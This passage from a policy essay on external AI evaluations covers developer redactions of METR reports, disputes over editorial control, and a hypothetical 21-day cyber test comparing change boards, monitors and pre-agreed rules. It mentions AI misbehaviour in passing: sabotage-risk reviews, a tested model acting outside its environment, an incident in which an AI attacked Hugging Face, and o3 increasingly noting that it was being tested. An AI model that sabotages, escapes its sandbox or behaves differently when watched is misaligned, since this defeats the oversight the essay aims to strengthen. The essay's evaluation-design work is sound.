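ISED accepts that evaluators must hide some things, either to prevent misuse or to keep the test valid. A test set about weapons could help someone build a weapon, details of a successful attack on a safeguard could help others repeat it, and published tasks may end up in the training data of later models. ISED suggests that evaluators instead describe how they built and checked the tasks, perhaps with made-up examples. Its list of what to withhold doesn't mention developers' trade secrets, which have caused most of the recent arguments.

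If a conclusion changes during an evaluation, the institute could also publish both versions, as METR has done with its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. In May, METR (2026) released its original and updated reviews of another report. Each set included an appendix on the differences, so readers didn't have to compare the documents line by line.

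### What a reader can judge after redaction

A developer may remove so much from the public version that outsiders can hardly check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful example for judging how much is left. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and over about eleven weeks Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff.

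Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR therefore added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports several findings that remained public. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated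 that it made them about twelve times as productive.

The confidence interval lies well above 1, so readers can tell that chance alone is unlikely to explain the faster growth in scores. They can also treat the twelvefold figure with caution, since it comes from people estimating their own productivity. But they have much less to go on when METR reports that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

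METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. Readers can use the table to see which conclusions to be careful with, but it can't replace a second opinion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

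The roadmap argument is a plausible reason to keep the evidence from competitors and the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. An auditor with the fuller extract could check both the finding and the need for each redaction. METR played part of this role in 2025, when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the public redactions justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025).

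An auditor should also compare the public summary with the full log, because a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have found it harder to raise that doubt.

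Many redactions matter much less than these. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated in one sentence that, except where noted, the redactions for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contained nothing important to its conclusions. A public summary of a change log could include a similar sentence and a short list of what is missing.

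### The dispute over who controls publication

An institute can publish an honest summary only if the developer lets it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

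Both companies rejected at least part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But Reuters had also seen a contract under which an evaluator couldn't publish confidential information without the developer's consent.

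By 15 October, Anthropic had published clearer terms for its most trusted tier of evaluators. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Evaluators in the lowest tier still need approval to publish.

McCandlish described the assessment of Anthropic's research speed as separate from the embedded evaluators, so it isn't a test of these new terms. Outsiders can't yet tell how narrow the "narrowly defined" redactions will be in practice.

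A developer with broad rights to block or redact a report may not use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. Even so, an author who knows that the developer can block a report may soften it without being asked.

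Readers can see a redaction if the evaluator marks it, but changes of wording leave no trace. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions hadn't changed. That may well be true, but readers can't check without the earlier wording.

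Another proposal is for a joint plan to treat the developer's edits to the public summary like any other change request. The log would contain the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the institute's answer. The developer could insist on removing a secret, but not the fact that a material change took place, the change's effect on the conclusion or either side's dissent. The auditor would see every edit, and the public summary would state how many the institute had accepted and how many it had rejected.

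Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of whether humans might lose control of AI is too immature for auditors simply to verify companies' claims, because there are no settled methods for doing so. She also thinks nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

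Change logs should be easier to publish than the evidence in METR's assessment, because most entries concern how an institute tests a model rather than how a developer trains it. A competitor would learn little of commercial value from reading that seven tasks were broken or that a token budget was too small. An entry about a new checkpoint might reveal more, since the developer may have to describe how it trained the checkpoint to show that old results still apply. The developer could keep that description in a sealed file, and the public summary could give the difference in scores between the old and new checkpoints without explaining its cause.

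## The three arrangements compared in a three-week test

Suppose that a testing institute has 21 days with a model before its release. Its main test is a set of 120 cyber tasks, and the developer must add stronger safeguards if the model solves more than half of them. The rest of the window is for other tests, expert work and the report. Four things then happen:

- On day 4, the model has solved 55 tasks (45.8%) with 10 million tokens per attempt, and the institute asks to raise the budget to 100 million. With the larger budget, the model will solve 63 (52.5%).
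- On day 9, the developer supplies a new checkpoint. It solves four more of the 200 anchor tasks than the old one, a rise of 2 points.
- On day 13, when both sides know the score, the developer asks to drop twelve of the solved tasks as contaminated.
- At the end of day 16, the model acts outside the test environment, and a tester stops every run.

As in the earlier example, dropping the twelve tasks would lower the score to 47.2%. A search of the failed tasks would find seven impossible ones, and removing those as well would raise the score to 50.5%.

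The case is hypothetical, and all three arrangements are proposals. Nobody seems to have published how long a board or monitor takes to review a change to an AI evaluation, so the times below are guesses.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Board: 3 days. Monitor, including the decision that follows its advice: 2 days. Rule: half a day to confirm the trigger |
| Testing that waits during a review | A quarter, or all of it after the emergency stop |
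| Reruns | Larger budget: 1 day. Comparing checkpoints: 1 day. Dropped tasks: none, because testers can rescore old runs. Restart: 1 day |
| Board's staff time | 5 working days per request: half a day for each of six members, and a day for each of the two people who write the technical note |
| Monitor's staff time | Three people at half time for 21 days |
| Rules' staff time | 5 working days to write each of four rules, and half a day to confirm a trigger |

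The earlier formula gives the days lost to each change. Whoever approves the larger budget, continuing 65 unfinished runs for up to 90 million more tokens each would also cost about $29,000, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens.

### The change board

The institute's members can approve the larger budget themselves after hearing the developer's members, but both sides must agree to apply the 50% threshold to it. In this example, they agree on day 7, and the change takes 1.75 days. The developer may still suspect that the institute wanted more tokens because the score was slightly too low to trigger the safeguards, and the institute has no good way to show otherwise.

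The board takes another three days to consider the new checkpoint. Both sides must accept it, and the institute decides whether the old results still apply. Since nobody agreed beforehand what a 2-point rise would mean, the board will probably spend much of the meeting discussing that. We assume that the institute keeps the old results and labels them as coming from the earlier checkpoint. This uses up another 1.75 days.

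The request to drop twelve tasks concerns the institute's methods, so the institute's members decide. The developer shows that the answers were in the training data, and the members agree to drop the tasks. The score falls to 47.2%, and the developer no longer has to add safeguards. A careful member might also have asked for a search of the failed tasks, but the board's procedure doesn't require one. The review takes 0.75 days.

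After the emergency stop, the board takes three days to approve a restart with tighter network controls, and no testing runs in the meantime. Repeating the interrupted runs takes a fourth day, which leaves one day of the window.

The final report can state that the board approved every change, but it must also disclose that the people who approved the removal knew it would bring the score below the threshold.

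### The independent monitor

The monitor sees the budget request but not the score. It can check from the run records, with the outcomes hidden, whether runs were reaching the limit while the model was still making progress. If it recommends the larger budget, the institute can show that someone who didn't know the score reached the same view. This addresses the developer's suspicion better than a board could, and it takes 1.5 days.

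A monitor adds less to the decision on the new checkpoint, which depends mainly on a measurement. The two days of review and one day of anchor tasks again take 1.5 days from the test.

The monitor is most useful on day 13. The monitor knows only that the developer has searched some of the tasks for faults, and asks for the same search of the rest. The institute could also check the claim of contamination with a method that OpenAI recommends, testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The monitor advises dropping all 19 faulty tasks, and the institute agrees. The score is 50.5%, so the developer must add safeguards. The review takes half a day away from testing.

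The restart goes less well. People chosen for their judgement about evidence may know little about network security, and the monitor can only make recommendations. If the developer and the institute disagree about the new settings, the test stays stopped. In this example, they agree after two days, so the test loses three days in all.

The report can state that someone who didn't know the scores reviewed the changes to the tests. It should list the monitor's members and who appointed them.

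### The pre-agreed rules

The plan has four rules, covering the token budget, new checkpoints, broken tasks and emergency stops. Anything they don't cover stays as it is.

The budget rule applies if the model solves at least six of the 120 tasks in the second half of its token budget. It has solved seven, so the coordinator confirms the trigger and testers continue the unfinished runs. The plan already sets the threshold for the larger budget, again at 50%. Both sides chose the trigger before there was a score, so it doesn't matter whether the institute was hoping for a higher one. The change takes about 1.1 days.

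The checkpoint rule requires a full rerun if the anchor scores differ by at least 5 points. They differ by 2, so the old results are kept and labelled. This also takes about 1.1 days.

The rule on broken tasks allows testers to drop no more than six. The developer wants to drop twelve, so the coordinator refuses within half a day and testing hardly slows. The score stays at 52.5% and the developer must add safeguards, but it includes twelve tasks whose answers the model had memorised. The report would have to disclose this and also give the score without those tasks.

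The emergency rule lets a tester stop the model but has no conditions for restarting it, so testing ends with five days unused. Writing those conditions in advance would be hard because the right ones depend on how the model got out.

### Results

| | Change board | Independent monitor | Pre-agreed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days lost, out of 21 | 8.25 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Staff needed | 20 working days | 31.5 working days | 21.5 working days, 20 of them before testing |
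| Protection against choices made after seeing results | Weak: everyone on the board may know the score | Strong for changes to the tests, if the scores stay hidden | Strong for changes that the rules cover, but valid corrections may fail |
| Handling of the unforeseen | Good but slow | Fair: it can advise on anything, but it can't settle a disagreement | Poor: testing stops and doesn't restart |
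| Final cyber score | 47.2%, no extra safeguards | 50.5%, extra safeguards | 52.5%, extra safeguards |

The same runs produce three different scores and two outcomes for the developer, so the choice of arrangement can decide whether a developer has to act. With so few tasks, none of the scores clearly differs from 50%, so the case doesn't show that the board let a dangerous model through.

The ranking by days lost could easily have been different. If the model had left its environment a day earlier, the rules would have lost about as many days as the board, and if it had left a day later, they would have matched the monitor. Without the incident, the rules would have lost 2.4 days, compared with 3.5 for the monitor and 4.25 for the board.

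The rules compare better on staff time than they first appear to. If the institute used the same four rules for four models, the time spent writing them would fall to five working days per model.

### A combined process

A proposed combined process would use each arrangement for the changes it handles best. Emergency stops and pre-agreed rules would work as described above. For any other material change, one decider from each side would rule within a day, according to who has authority over the matter. But if the proposer had seen relevant results, a monitor who hadn't seen them would first give a written opinion. Disagreements between the deciders would go to the board.

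The four changes would then go as follows.

| Change | Who decides | Review | What testers rerun | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | The budget rule, once the coordinator confirms the trigger | Half a day | Unfinished runs continue | 1.125 |
| New checkpoint | The checkpoint rule, once the results keeper confirms the difference | Half a day | 200 anchor tasks on both checkpoints | 1.125 |
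| Twelve contaminated tasks | The institute's decider, after the monitor's opinion | Two days | Nothing | 0.5 |
| Restart after the stop | Both deciders | One day | Interrupted runs | 2 |

The total is 4.75 days, 3.5 fewer than with the board alone, but the process takes more staff time. Writing the four rules takes 20 working days, confirming two triggers takes one, and the deciders spend three. If the monitor is on call, its three members might each spend one day preparing and two on the contamination request, which adds nine. That makes 33 working days, 13 more than with the board. Saving 3.5 days for each person working on the test makes up for those 13 days if there are six people (21 working days saved), but not if there are three (10.5 saved).

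One day may be far too little time to approve a restart. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to review roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. A single model using an open network connection is a much smaller problem, and a day might be enough. If finding the cause took five days, every arrangement would lose the rest of the window.

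The combined process also doesn't revisit an earlier decision when a later one affects it. On day 9, keeping the old results looked reasonable because the new checkpoint was only slightly better. After 19 tasks are removed, the old checkpoint has solved 51 of 101, and one fewer would put it below the threshold. If the two checkpoints' results differ on 15% of the anchor tasks, the new one could truly be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. The deciders should therefore reopen the question and run the new checkpoint on the 101 tasks. If this takes a day, the total time lost rises to 5.75 days.

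If they don't, the report can state that the earlier checkpoint scored 50.5%, but not that the released model did. It should also state that the 19 tasks were removed after the score was known, list the tests that testers had to cut, and describe what the model did on day 16, even though the plan didn't cover it.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on the damage that AI agents do, describes a test whose harness and tasks were frozen before any held-out models ran. The researchers later ran two Claude models under the same protocol and reported those results in full, but left them out of every confirmatory total because the plan had classed such runs as exploratory. An institute's report could likewise label each result as planned, changed under a rule, or changed after the scores were known.

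A few sentences are enough to disclose a harmless change. Gringras and Salahshoor disclosed that they had changed a price limit in their registered plan because every model in the group would have passed the original one. They gave the old and new definitions and explained that no reported result depended on the change.

### A five-day window

Rules work better than boards or monitors when the test window is short. Suppose a developer supplies a new checkpoint at the start of day 2 of a five-day test. If a board takes three days to decide, the comparison runs will finish just as the window closes. Using a monitor would leave one day for other tests, and using a rule would leave two and a half days.

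Some real evaluations have windows this short. METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and finished its evaluations on 9 September, according to miclchen's timeline. Charnock and colleagues write in their paper on external access that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. An elaborate change procedure won't fix that. Even under the rules, a larger budget and a new checkpoint would take 2.25 of the five days, so it may be better to leave the budget alone and report the score as a lower bound.

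A monitor could still help with the contaminated tasks. Rescoring doesn't require access to the model, so the monitor could give its opinion after testing ends, as long as the report isn't out yet and the developer hasn't decided on safeguards.

### A 60-day window

In a 60-day test, approval speed matters much less. The same four changes would take 14% of the window under a board, 11% under a monitor and 8% under the combined process. If the model left its environment at the same relative point, around day 46, rules alone would come last. The test would lose its final two weeks, bringing the total loss to about 16 days, or 27% of the window.

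This assumes that a longer test has no more changes than a short one, which is unlikely. If changes arrived at the same rate, there would be about eleven, and the board would again use 39% of the window. The developer might also supply several checkpoints. The sample checkpoint rule expires after two replacements, so the deciders would have to rule on any further replacements.

A long window strengthens the case for a monitor because people have more time to learn the scores and act on them. But three half-time members would use 90 working days, so it would be better to have them on call. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use the extra time to repeat tests for more reliable statistics. Repeating tests would help more here than any procedure because the score is so close to the threshold.

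### Two institutes at once

UK AISI and CAISI both tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before release. If two institutes and a developer each sent three members to a joint board, and each member had an 80% chance of being free on a given day, all nine would be free on only 13% of days. Three deciders would all be free on 51% of days.

Under rules, the two institutes could reach different decisions, because each would probably use its own secret anchor tasks. If a new checkpoint is truly 5 points better, each institute's rule has about a 50% chance of triggering a full rerun, so half the time one institute would rerun its tests while the other kept its old results. The plans could require both institutes to rerun if either rule triggers. That would catch a 5-point rise 75% of the time instead of 50%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate from 7% to about 14%.

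A shared monitor looks more attractive here because its cost would be spread over two tests, and it could compare similar requests without telling either institute the other's scores. However, it would hold confidential information from three organisations, which may make it harder to appoint.

The institutes shouldn't have to change their methods together. Two different evaluations can reveal more than two copies of the same one, and they can still share a baseline. OpenAI, for example, asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, whatever other harness they use. Only new checkpoints and emergency stops need coordination, because both affect everyone testing the model.

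### Continuous access

If evaluators work inside the company with no fixed end date, a slow decision delays a finding but doesn't remove a test from the plan. In that case, counting the days lost is a poor way to compare the arrangements.

A new checkpoint also interrupts testing less, because evaluators can follow the model through training. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which mentions of being tested appeared in 2% of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 early in a training run and in over 20% later. A test of one checkpoint would miss that trend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

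Access becomes the main thing to negotiate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how this will work in a six-week assessment due to start in early December 2026. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

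This change procedure has one decider and a public log. The publicity gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause, but a refusal stands unless someone at OpenAI or its foundation overturns it. Reporting is also limited. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, although the committee will receive its full findings. Similarly, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

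Continuous access makes a monitor more necessary, because embedded evaluators see results every day, and those results inevitably influence which test they choose next. That is fine for exploration, but someone who hasn't seen the results should review any change the evaluators want to make to a test that decides whether the developer must act. A board would have little to do, since evaluators such as METR already set their own priorities within the agreed access. Rules would be useful mainly for starting an investigation, for example when the model's mentions of being tested double between checkpoints.

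The combined process takes 33 working days, a small addition to the roughly 500 that Apollo's six staff will spend on their four-month assessment at OpenAI.

### The case for using one arrangement alone

A board is the best choice for a first joint test. The two sides don't yet know what tends to go wrong, so any rules they wrote would be guesswork, and they may not know anyone they would both accept as a monitor. A board uses the people already involved and can consider any problem. Its slowness is also partly due to the assumption that it takes three days to decide. A board that decided in one day would lose 4.75 days in the 21-day case, the same as the combined process, and would need 13 fewer working days of staff time. Its members would have to be on call in overlapping time zones, and they would still know the scores.

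A monitor is worth having on its own when a lot depends on one number and outsiders trust neither side. If a score of 49% instead of 51% would save a developer a month's delay, readers will doubt any correction that makes that difference, even one the institute supports. They have more reason to accept the correction if someone who didn't know the score recommended it. The monitor can be wrong, and a developer can ignore it, but readers could see both in the change log.

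Rules suit routine tests that an institute repeats on many models, because it can check each rule against earlier results and spread the work of writing it over many tests. They also suit institutes that depend on a developer's goodwill. An evaluator who has to argue for a costly rerun on day 9 may worry about whether the developer will invite the institute back. With a rule, the evaluator only has to report that the scores differed by 5 points, because the developer agreed months ago to what happens next.
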